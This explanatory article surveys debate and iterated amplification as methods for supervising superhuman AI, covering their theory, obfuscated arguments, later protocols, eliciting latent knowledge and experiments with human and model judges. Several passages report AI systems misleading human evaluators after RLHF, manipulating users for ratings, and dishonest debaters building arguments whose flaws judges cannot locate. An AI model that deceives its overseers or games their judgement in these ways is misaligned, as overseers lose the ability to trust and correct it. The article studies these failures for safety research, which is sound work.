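# Can AI Debate or Iterated Amplification Let People Supervise Superhuman AI?

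## What are debate and iterated amplification, and how could they help people supervise a stronger AI?

Debate and iterated amplification are proposed methods for training AI systems to do work that people cannot check unaided. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to AI assistants, and a new AI model learns to give the same answer on its own. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI, including Paul Christiano, published papers on both in 2018. Christiano had been writing about amplification since at least 2017.

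Debate and iterated amplification are approaches to scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI in a way that stays reliable as the AI becomes more capable than its supervisors. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. According to *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), the difficulty is that oversight must remain reliable even when the overseer could not reproduce the reasoning under review.

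### Training from human feedback

A machine-learning system learns from a training signal, which is a label, a score or some other measure of how well it did. In the game of Go, a program can compute that signal from the rules. For most useful work, no program can, so people supply the signal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed how people can do this with little feedback. People compared pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour, a second model learned to predict their choices, and the agent was trained to behave in ways the second model predicted people would prefer. The agents learned Atari games and simulated robot movement, although people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' behaviour.

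Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and with a variant in which another AI model gives the feedback. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), human feedback is expensive, and AI feedback can be brittle or open to exploitation.

All of this assumes that the person can tell good work from bad. People can recognise a backflip even if they can't do one, but they can't look over an economic policy or the defences of a large computer network and see whether the work is sound. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale". Waiting for results doesn't solve the problem, because it may take ten years to find out whether a transit system was designed well. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives an example closer to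 current practice, an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in the quantitative social sciences.

When the evaluator is weak, training rewards work that looks good, even if it isn't. An agent that maximises reported user satisfaction may learn to deceive users or manipulate them into giving high ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found a similar effect in experiments on question answering and programming, where models trained with an imperfect reward learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models were wrong. When the researchers instead used a reward that tracked true correctness, correctness rose, human approval rose only slightly or even fell, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers grew much less than it had under the imperfect reward. So the problem came largely from the training signal, which debate and amplification are meant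 to improve.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define the game as follows:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The reward is zero-sum: one debater's gain is the other's loss.

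Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no reply left that it expects to change the judge's mind. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because she has conceded that Bali is better than Alaska. The judge alone might never have thought of the passport, but Alice had every reason to because it helped her case.

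The debate game trains a model by having it play against a copy of itself. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate. Because human time is limited, another model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most of the games. The original rules don't require either debater to defend a false claim, and both may give the same answer.

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Intuitively, a liar has to make the lie fit every surrounding fact, while the opponent needs to find only one that it doesn't fit. Irving and colleagues tested this informally with people. Two players saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge did not, and each player could reveal a single pixel. Lying turned out to be extremely difficult. For example, a player who falsely claimed the photograph showed a dog had to explain away the cat's green eye, perhaps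 as a blade of grass, and then explain why the green stopped just above and below it.

Few hard questions can be settled as clearly as a photograph settles this one, as the same paper acknowledges. A judge may hold on to a false belief whatever the argument. Sophisticated reasoning may depend on concepts the judge does not have. A strong enough AI might even talk a person into something dangerous through text alone, a concern the paper credits to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Later work added another problem, the obfuscated argument, which is a false argument with so many steps that neither debater can locate the flaw.

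### Why a short debate might settle a long question

The theoretical case comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this analysis, the human judge is replaced by a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. The aim is to determine which questions H can settle with different kinds of help.

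| Help for the judge | Condition for "yes" | Problems covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One adviser offers a proof x | Some x makes H accept | NP |
| Alice makes a claim x, Bob replies with y | Some x makes H accept whatever y Bob gives | Σ₂P |
| Alice and Bob alternate for polynomially many turns | Alice has a winning move at each turn, whatever Bob does | PSPACE |

Alone, the judge can solve problems in the class P. With one adviser who supplies a checkable proof, the judge can also judge answers to problems in NP. For example, the judge may be unable to fill in a giant sudoku but can check a completed one. With optimal debate of polynomial length, the judge can judge answers to any problem in PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. This follows from a textbook theorem that turns any PSPACE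 problem into a chain of the form "there is a move for Alice such that for every reply by Bob there is a move for Alice…", ending in a check that the judge can perform. The debaters play out this chain in the roles of Alice and Bob.

Counting primes shows how debate works. Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes lie below 2³⁰, roughly a billion. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half, which fixes the count for the upper half by subtraction. If her total is wrong, at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they repeat the process until a single number remains after 30 halvings. The judge only has to do some additions and subtractions and check whether that number is prime. If Alice's initial counts were correct, Bob has no way to win.

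This result assumes optimal play, meaning that the debaters have unlimited computing power and always find the best move. It also assumes that the judge, though limited, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE. They argue that the judge's weakness would not, in principle, limit what the system could learn. They also had no theory showing that training would reach optimal play and stay there. For example, both debaters might become honest and, without practice, lose the skill of exposing lies, so that whichever debater lied first would start to win.

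Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out further gaps. Human judgement is noisy and expensive, and real debaters have limited computing power, so an honest debater needs a strategy it can carry out within that limit. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises a different objection, that an AI's advantage over people probably lies less in computation than in facts it has learned and people have not. It argues that even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems, let alone PSPACE-hard ones, and that theory should start from learning. This objection weakens the analogy with complexity theory more than it weakens debate itself, since two debaters can also argue before a judge who knows less than they do.

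The 2018 paper's one formal experiment was of that kind and used MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a neural network that saw only those pixels. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels and 88.9% from six pixels chosen in a debate. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. In these debates, the liar had to name the false digit in advance. Without that rule, accuracy fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four, because the liar could adapt its claim as the game went on.

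These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. A search program with full access to the judge played both sides, no person took part, and the players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. The comparison with random pixels also doesn't separate the effect of competition between the players from the effect of choosing pixels carefully.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

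Christiano's scheme starts from the observation that people already get more done by delegating. Let H be a person and A[n] the AI model after n rounds of training. Each round has two steps:

- **Amplify(H, A[n])**: the person answers questions with the help of many copies of A[n]. The person picks subquestions, the copies answer them, and the person combines the results. This team is slower than A[n] alone but gives better answers.
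- **Distil**: a new model trains to reproduce the team's answers directly, at the speed of a single model.

The whole algorithm, iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is one line:

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates the division of labour with network security. A person may be unable to judge a complete defence plan, but can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. These parts are split further until a person can do each task directly, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The assumption that hard questions in general can be divided this way is called the factored cognition hypothesis.

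The loop has a precedent in AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that DeepMind trained without human games. Its network suggests promising moves, a search that takes much more computation uses those suggestions to find better ones, and the network then learns to predict the result of the search. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) proposes the same cycle for general tasks, but without the known score that the search in Go optimises. Good advice and good policy have no such score, and Christiano wants to avoid a powerful search that optimises the nearest measurable substitute. In IDA the goal enters only through how the person divides questions and weighs the answers.

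Christiano argues by induction that each round should stay aligned, meaning that the model keeps trying to do what the person wants. The first model imitates a person on ordinary tasks, so it should behave much as that person would. A team of such models under the person's direction should then pursue the person's aims too, since every member acts as a well-meaning human assistant would. The next model learns to copy the team through narrow imitation or close supervision, which should introduce no new aims. The whole team oversees this training, so the overseer is more capable than the model being trained. If both steps preserve alignment, the argument applies again at the next round, but both are big assumptions. Christiano acknowledged in 2017 that a small chance of failure might grow exponentially over the rounds, and put the chance that the basic strategy would eventually work at perhaps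 as high as 50%.

Christiano also required a safe method to be competitive, meaning that it should produce systems about as capable and as cheap as the best unsafe ones. Otherwise the developers most willing to accept risk would build the strongest systems, and only worldwide coordination could stop them. Distillation helps meet this requirement because the finished product is an ordinary model that runs at ordinary cost. Training does cost more, and he sketched a tolerable budget for it. In his sketch, learning the reward and making the model robust add 10% to the cost of training. Each call to the amplified overseer costs 1,000 times as much as a call to the model, but there is only one for every 10,000 calls to the model, so the overseer adds another 10% (0.01% × 1,000). The total overhead is 20%.

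In experiments published in 2018, Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could learn at all, using five algorithmic puzzles. One was to find the shortest path through a network of 64 points. In another, the model sees a fixed shuffle of 64 items and must work out where an item ends up after k repetitions. This question can be decomposed into smaller ones. To find the item's place after 2k repetitions, one can ask where it is after k, then ask the same question again from there. A hand-written program supplied these decompositions in place of a human, and the model never saw the correct answers to the full problems. It learned nearly as fast as a model trained on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 sample decompositions per puzzle, while direct training took tens of millions of examples. So the loop can be stable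 and efficient when good decompositions exist. As the paper notes, the experiments did not test whether people can supply them for real work.

### One question, two methods

Suppose a city must choose between two transit designs. That question can be split into ten subquestions, such as construction cost, expected use and reliability. Splitting each of those into ten, and each of the results into ten again, gives 1,000 questions small enough for a person to answer.

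If people carried out amplification over the whole tree, they would have to answer 1,000 questions at the bottom and combine ten answers into one 111 times. Distillation spares them most of this work. In the first round, A[0] answers bottom questions, a person combines the answers ten at a time, and A[1] learns to give the combined answers directly. The second round repeats this one level up. After the third round, A[3] imitates the entire tree and answers the city's question in a single pass. No person has to combine more than ten answers at once during this process.

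Debate follows one path through the tree. Alice names the better design and gives ten sub-answers that support her choice. Bob disputes one of them, say the maintenance cost. Alice supports that figure with ten more answers, Bob disputes one of those, and after a third step the argument is down to a single bottom question, perhaps what a comparable line spent on track repairs last year. The judge checks that answer and, at each of the three steps, whether Alice's ten answers support the one above. The other 999 bottom questions go unexamined, which is reasonable only if Bob knows the tree well enough to choose a path that leads to an error, if there is one. If he does and Alice still wins, her win is evidence that the answers on the other paths are right too.

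In amplification, a mistake in any of the 1,000 answers can spread to the answers that depend on it, while in debate a mistake does harm if Bob fails to find it. The methods also differ in who chooses the questions. Basic amplification relies on a person, or a model that imitates one, to think of useful subquestions. Debate trains an opponent to find the most damaging subquestion, which helps when no human could find it. Suppose a judge can compare any two of 1,000 holiday destinations. A debate needs two statements, one in which Alice names the best place and one in which Bob fails to name a better one. Amplification by pairwise comparison needs about ten levels of subquestions.

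Irving and colleagues nevertheless regard the two methods as roughly equivalent. PSPACE can be defined in terms of either polynomially long games or polynomially deep recursion, and small changes to either method bring it closer to the other. Christiano has written that he and Irving expect the methods to succeed or fail together.

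## Can a hard question be broken into steps that a limited judge can check?

Both methods depend on the factored cognition hypothesis. Amplification needs someone to split a question into parts that people or models can answer with little context, and debate needs the dispute to narrow to a step that the judge can check. People can test part of this hypothesis without AI.

### Ought's experiment with film reviews

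The research nonprofit Ought ran tests of this kind to learn whether IDA, debate and related approaches were viable, according to Owain Evans, one of the researchers. In the experiment reported in Ought (2020), an expert read a full film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it. Some claims were meant to be true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert supported the claim, even if it was false, with subclaims and short quotations, and another expert added quotations that counted against it. The judges never saw the review. Each saw a single step, such as one subclaim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and the claim counted as true only if every step passed.

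Ought analysed 2,722 judgements on 49 claims, of which about half were true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With thresholds that Ought chose to keep false acceptances low, accuracy was 55% for the claim alone, 65% with quotations, and 69% with both subclaims and quotations. The version with both accepted only one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones. These figures are probably too favourable because Ought fitted the thresholds to the same data, and other settings gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The results also don't establish that the extra level of subclaims helped.

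Some mistakes came from dividing up the text. Quotations calling a film's characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats" seemed to support the false claim that the film featured high-school activists. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the review and no short quotation conveyed it. True claims failed for a similar reason, because a reviewer can praise a film over a whole paragraph without writing one sentence that reads as praise.

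Ought's trees had at most two levels, and it expected larger ones to capture such nuances. But larger trees give judges more chances to err. If judges wrongly reject a valid step 5% of the time, they will accept a sound 20-step argument only 36% of the time. A good result on small trees would have supported the hypothesis, but its supporters could still attribute a poor result to the trees' size. Ought later turned to building Elicit, an AI research assistant, and the hypothesis remained contested.

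### Is checking easier than doing?

Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. He pointed out that most computer scientists believe some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. He also noted that spectators can follow a match they could never play in, buyers can compare phones they could not build, and reviewing a paper takes far less work than writing one. If he is right, people can supervise an AI that is better than they are, especially with help from other AI models in evaluating its work.

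John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, made the opposing case the same year. He argued that the comparison with NP begs the question because NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. His counterexample was a program that halts, meaning it eventually stops running. Such a program is easy to write, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program halts. Another of his counterexamples was the single-hose portable air conditioner, which gets good ratings even though it draws warm outdoor air into the house to replace the air it blows out. Buyers feel the cold air in front of the machine and don't notice the warm air coming in elsewhere.

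Neither example shows that evaluation is usually harder. A cooperative programmer can write a program that anyone can see will halt. Checking becomes a problem when the author has a reason to make the work hard to check, as a debater who has to defend a false answer does.

### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes, Christiano and others at OpenAI studied this situation with human debaters. In *Writeup*, they say they wanted evaluators to be able to get correct and helpful answers from experts without being experts themselves. Debaters argued for opposing answers to physics problems. The judges had passed a short test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

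At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or by using ambiguous words and settling on a meaning later. The researchers responded by changing the rules. For example, they added cross-examination, in which a debater can question a saved copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy has no record of the later argument, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. People can't be copied, so in human debates a teammate who had read only the earlier part could take the copy's place.

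In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was wrong, although neither could locate the error. The honest debater could only tell the judge that an error existed somewhere, and the dishonest one could reply that a real error would be easy to point out. The researchers found no rule that fixed this problem.

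Building such an argument takes little skill. To defend a false answer F, the debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is false, and the debater doesn't need to know which. The debater can then split each claim in the same way to get four claims, then eight, and so on, with one false claim in each set.

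Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw. An honest debater who can only guess where the flaw is will lose 999 debates out of 1,000. Repeatedly splitting the argument in half doesn't help, because a debater who guesses at each of the ten splits finds the flaw only about once in 1,024 debates. A judge who checked steps at random would have to check 950 for a 95% chance of finding it. Now suppose the conclusion can be false only if at least 100 steps are wrong. If it is false, 30 random checks will find an error about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is robust in this way or small enough for random checks to find a single flaw.

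The judge can't just distrust long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long. In one honest physics argument, the researchers had expanded less than half of the tree after writing out about 30 claims. Where the debaters disagreed about a final claim, one might put its probability at nearly 100% and the other at 96%, a difference few lay judges could assess.

Someone can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. For example, fast tests prove that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its prime factors. A dishonest debater can pick a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which would be able to factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would work, since a judge could learn that factoring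 a number is much harder than testing whether it is prime. They found no similar warning sign in the physics arguments.

Amplification faces the same problem even though it has no opponent. In a comment on the update, Barnes explained that the equivalent is a decomposition with questions that the model can't answer. For example, 1,000 assistants might each search one range of numbers for a factor of RSA-2048. If each replies that its range probably contains none, nearly all of them are right. The person who combines the replies wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and distillation trains the next model to repeat the error. Without unpacking the whole tree of questions, the person can't always distinguish it from one that led to a correct answer.

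### Doubly-efficient debate

The theory from 2018 avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find any flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped that assumption for the honest debater in their work on doubly-efficient debate. In their protocol, Alice writes out her complete argument, Bob reads all of it and points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the 1,000-step example, Bob no longer has to guess, because he can check the steps one by one.

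Their theorem covers any computation of T steps in which some steps call on human judgement. With cross-examination, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Another theorem allows for variation in people's answers. It treats each human judgement as a probability and assumes that if none of these probabilities changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ, where K measures how sensitive the result is to the human judgements. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repetition can raise this rate. The number of human judgements grows with K². In one example from the paper, Alice reviews studies on caffeine and learning and estimates a 75% chance that a person would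 find a clear flaw in a particular study. If Bob disputes this estimate, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if roughly three quarters of them find the flaw.

This takes little human effort when K is small. But if 1,000 judgements must all be right, K can be close to 1,000 and K² about a million, so a debate would take more human effort than reading the whole argument. Legal contracts may be like this, since a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars.

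Requiring the complete argument to be written out is a stronger restriction. The AI must be able to produce it, and a patient person must in principle be able to check it from beginning to end. An AI may reach a sound conclusion through reasoning that can't be written as an argument of manageable length. The theorems also assume that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately, and they do not show what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions.

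### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, went back to exploring one path through a large tree, but changed what the opponent has to do:

1. Bob estimates the probability that Alice's answer is right.
2. Alice divides the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
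5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

When Alice correctly predicts the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to the error's size. Bob's estimates at each level are compared with his estimates at the level above, and the last one is compared with human judgement. The stakes rise with each level, so Alice gains more by exposing Bob's errors late than she lost earlier.

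Suppose the 1,000-step argument is arranged in three levels, with each claim split into ten subclaims. Bob believes that one of the first ten subclaims is false but doesn't know which, so he gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice doesn't know either. She will probably pick a true subclaim, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1. If she hides the flaw again, his estimate is off by about 0.01 at the next level and 0.001 at the one after. Alice earns almost nothing, even though Bob never found the flaw.

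The theorem guarantees honest Alice a minimum expected payoff, however much computing power Bob has, if she can answer every subclaim in her argument and the argument is stable. It also shows that for any dishonest Alice, some possible Bob, who needs not too much more computing power than she does, can limit her average payoff to roughly that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. This limit holds even if the argument is unstable. When the conditions fail, the method should therefore err by rejecting true answers rather than by rewarding false ones.

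An argument is stable with parameter ρ if the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong when each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works and the conclusion follows the majority. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of levels. With three levels, the majority argument needs about 64 debates. The argument with ten necessary subclaims needs about 1,000, which is no better than choosing a path at random.

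So prover-estimator debate helps little with mathematical proofs and other arguments in which every step matters. Many of the honest physics arguments in Barnes's project were like this, so the method could leave both them and the obfuscated arguments unrewarded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It is not yet known whether enough important questions have stable arguments.

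The bound on Bob's computation contains the factor 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of subclaims per level. With ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion. The proof constructs Bob by a procedure that requires the true answers, so it shows that a suitable Bob exists but doesn't give a way to train him. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which a version dated July 2026 corrects.

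Stability also matters without debate. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that two debaters may differ in ability and that both may be untruthful. They prove that a single AI can convince a judge if the result would stay the same when a small fraction ε of the human judgements are wrong. In one of their protocols, the judge needs on the order of 1/ε judgements, or about 100 if ε is 1%. They suggest making tasks more robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes, but several people can share a misconception.

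### How much must the judge read, and can the debaters learn?

The judge's time is also limited. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. For a computation with s elementary operations, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob names one he says is wrong. The judge reads its address, its result and its two inputs. With about a million operations, that is 20 + 3 = 23 bits.

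The paper also proves that this logarithmic growth holds for every problem that debate can efficiently decide, which is essentially PSPACE. The result is encouraging about how much human time debate would need, but it doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, because it again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The paper doesn't test whether debates between real language models need so little reading.

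All of these theorems describe how a well-trained debater could play. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* examines whether debaters can learn to play that way from the judge's verdicts alone, without knowing the judge's standards in advance. In some of the cases it constructs, opposing debaters can't learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. These mathematical examples undercut the assumption that competition is always the best way to train debaters, though they don't show that cooperation works better in practice.

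The same work shows that a judge's errors can multiply a learner's mistakes. A learner can master some problems with d mistakes when every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts on those problems force a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct labels apart from k wrong ones, the error rate can eventually fall to the rate of wrong labels, whereas in debate it may stay several times higher.

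### What decomposition may miss

Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, recounted Barnes's experiments on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026. He said of obfuscated arguments, "We don't have a good solution to this problem." He added that any form of scalable oversight, including amplification, could run into it once AI systems go beyond what people can reliably supervise. His assessment carries weight because he helped to invent debate and co-authored both proposed repairs.

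Barnes and Christiano had already suspected in 2020 that better rules for debate would not be enough. Debate is suited to checking what a model knows through step-by-step reasoning, but a model can also know something because it learned a pattern from a great deal of data. An experienced physicist may rightly be 90% sure of an answer because a certain method has worked on hundreds of earlier problems, yet be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Christiano's first response was learning the prior, an approach that aims to make a model's generalisations from data trustworthy in themselves.

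He then turned to eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. In December 2021 his new organisation, the Alignment Research Center, published his report on the problem, written with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. In their example, an AI guards a diamond and can predict what a security camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage looks fine, although the AI's internal model may represent the theft. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that uses this internal model to report whether the diamond is still there.

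A reporter, a model trained to answer questions about what an AI knows, could learn to translate that knowledge or to predict what a person would conclude from the footage. Both give the same answers wherever people can check them, so training on those cases doesn't favour the translator. Debate and amplification could help people understand more cases and so provide better training data. But "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" objects that an AI may gain knowledge in training faster than any process of explanation can make it understandable to people. The report found no training method that would reliably produce the translator in that situation.

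## Do judges reach better answers when AI systems debate?

Even if a model can't turn everything it knows into an argument, debate may help with the questions where it can. To test this, researchers compare judges who read a debate with judges who get other help or none. They need questions that the judges can't answer on their own but whose answers the researchers know.

Ajeya Cotra proposed one way to arrange this in 2021, which researchers now call sandwiching. Non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are at some task but worse than experts, and try to get expert-level work from it without expert help. Experts then check the results. Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022, with answer keys in place of the experts. People who chatted with an unreliable language model answered hard questions better than either they or the model did alone. But nobody had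 told the model to mislead them, so the experiment didn't test what happens when an AI argues for a wrong answer.

Debate also needs models that can find faults in each other's work, an ability OpenAI studied separately. In 2022 it found that critiques written by a model helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was also harder to criticise. In 2024 OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find bugs in computer code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that such critics sometimes invent problems. People working with CriticGPT reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT alone, and caught about as many real ones. A judge who can't tell real flaws from invented ones needs the second debater to answer the critic.

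### Debates about a hidden text

Most of the early debate experiments used information asymmetry, in which the debaters can read a source text that the judge can't. The first results, from two 2022 studies by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, were discouraging. Participants saw human-written arguments for the right and the wrong answer to questions about a long passage they had not fully read. Neither one round of argument nor two significantly improved their accuracy.

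Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, got a better result at New York University with longer debates and stronger debaters. They recruited 19 people, 12 of them from the university's debate team, to argue and judge questions about science-fiction stories. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short, verified quotations. After each round the judge gave a probability for each answer and decided whether to continue, with a small points deduction for continuing.

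The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. Debates also took fewer rounds, 2.7 on average against 4, and revealed only 3.5% of the story. The scoring rule penalised delay and misplaced confidence, and the average judge in a consultancy would have scored better by answering "50%" at the start.

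The judges' mistakes suggest why an opponent helps. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge never got the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, whereas an opponent in a debate can quote it. In debates, the most common problem, found in 46% of errors, was that the honest debater overlooked useful evidence. In a quarter of the debate errors, the judge stopped after one round, before the debaters could answer each other's opening statements.

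When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate lost its advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it was the consultant for a wrong answer, compared with 60% when the dishonest consultant was human. When GPT-4 argued for the right answer, they were right only 74% of the time. Michael and colleagues concluded that as advisers become more skilled, judges do better with debate and worse with consultancy. That is plausible, but GPT-4's results did not differ significantly from the humans' in either format. The team had also added consultancy and the AI debaters partway through the project, so the groups were not fully comparable.

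Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, made the AI debaters more persuasive. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to win the judge's approval. The debates lasted three rounds and drew on the same collection of stories. The team tested both human judges and language models. Here are the results of the two studies:

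| Debaters and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: human debaters, human judges | – | 74% | 84% |
| 2023: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | – | 80% | 78% |
| 2024: GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| 2024: GPT-4-Turbo debaters, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters, made from four language models with different amounts of this selection. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. Judges were therefore more accurate when two copies of a more persuasive debater faced each other, whereas making a consultant more persuasive made them less accurate. Debate's supporters had hoped for this result, because the selection used only predicted approval, not the correct answers. Still, choosing the best of 16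 arguments applies much weaker pressure than training a model against the judge.

The paper won a best paper award at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, a small replication, Fleming found that debate still helped without any selection for persuasiveness. But both studies hid the text from the judge, who therefore had a lot to gain from seeing the right quotation. When Khan and colleagues gave a model judge the whole story, it reached 92.5% accuracy without any debate.

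### When nothing is hidden from the judge

A superhuman AI would have advantages over its supervisors besides having read things they hadn't. To test debate more broadly, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind used nine tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Those six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, and one included images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

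Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. When an article was hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge answering alone, except with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B. Judges did best when they could read the article themselves. When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed. On the text-only tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did better alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as capable as the debaters.

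Consultancy is easier to beat than the judge's unaided accuracy because the experiments have the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who would answer 85% of questions correctly alone would drop to 50% by believing every consultant. A debate that left this judge at 80% would beat consultancy by 30 points but still be worse than no debate at all. The judge's unaided accuracy is easy to beat only when the judge lacks essential information, as in the experiments with hidden stories.

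Kenton and colleagues also let the adviser argue for the answer it thought was right, which is closer to how people use AI. On the text-only tasks without a hidden article, it chose correctly on 84% of questions. Judges found a lone adviser about as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. When an opponent argued the other side, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. That may be better for training even where overall accuracy doesn't improve.

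Other findings were less encouraging. Three rounds of debate were no better than one, and stronger debaters raised accuracy less than in Khan and colleagues' study. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that experiments of this kind don't generalise to other oversight methods. They propose measuring how much better an AI scores by telling the truth than by deceiving the judge, which is closer to what matters in training.

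### Judges who already have an opinion

People often have prior opinions about real questions, unlike the plot of an obscure science-fiction story, and a debater could exploit those opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change. In the first version of their results, debate raised accuracy on COVID-19 claims by about seven percentage points, while consultancy lowered it by about one.

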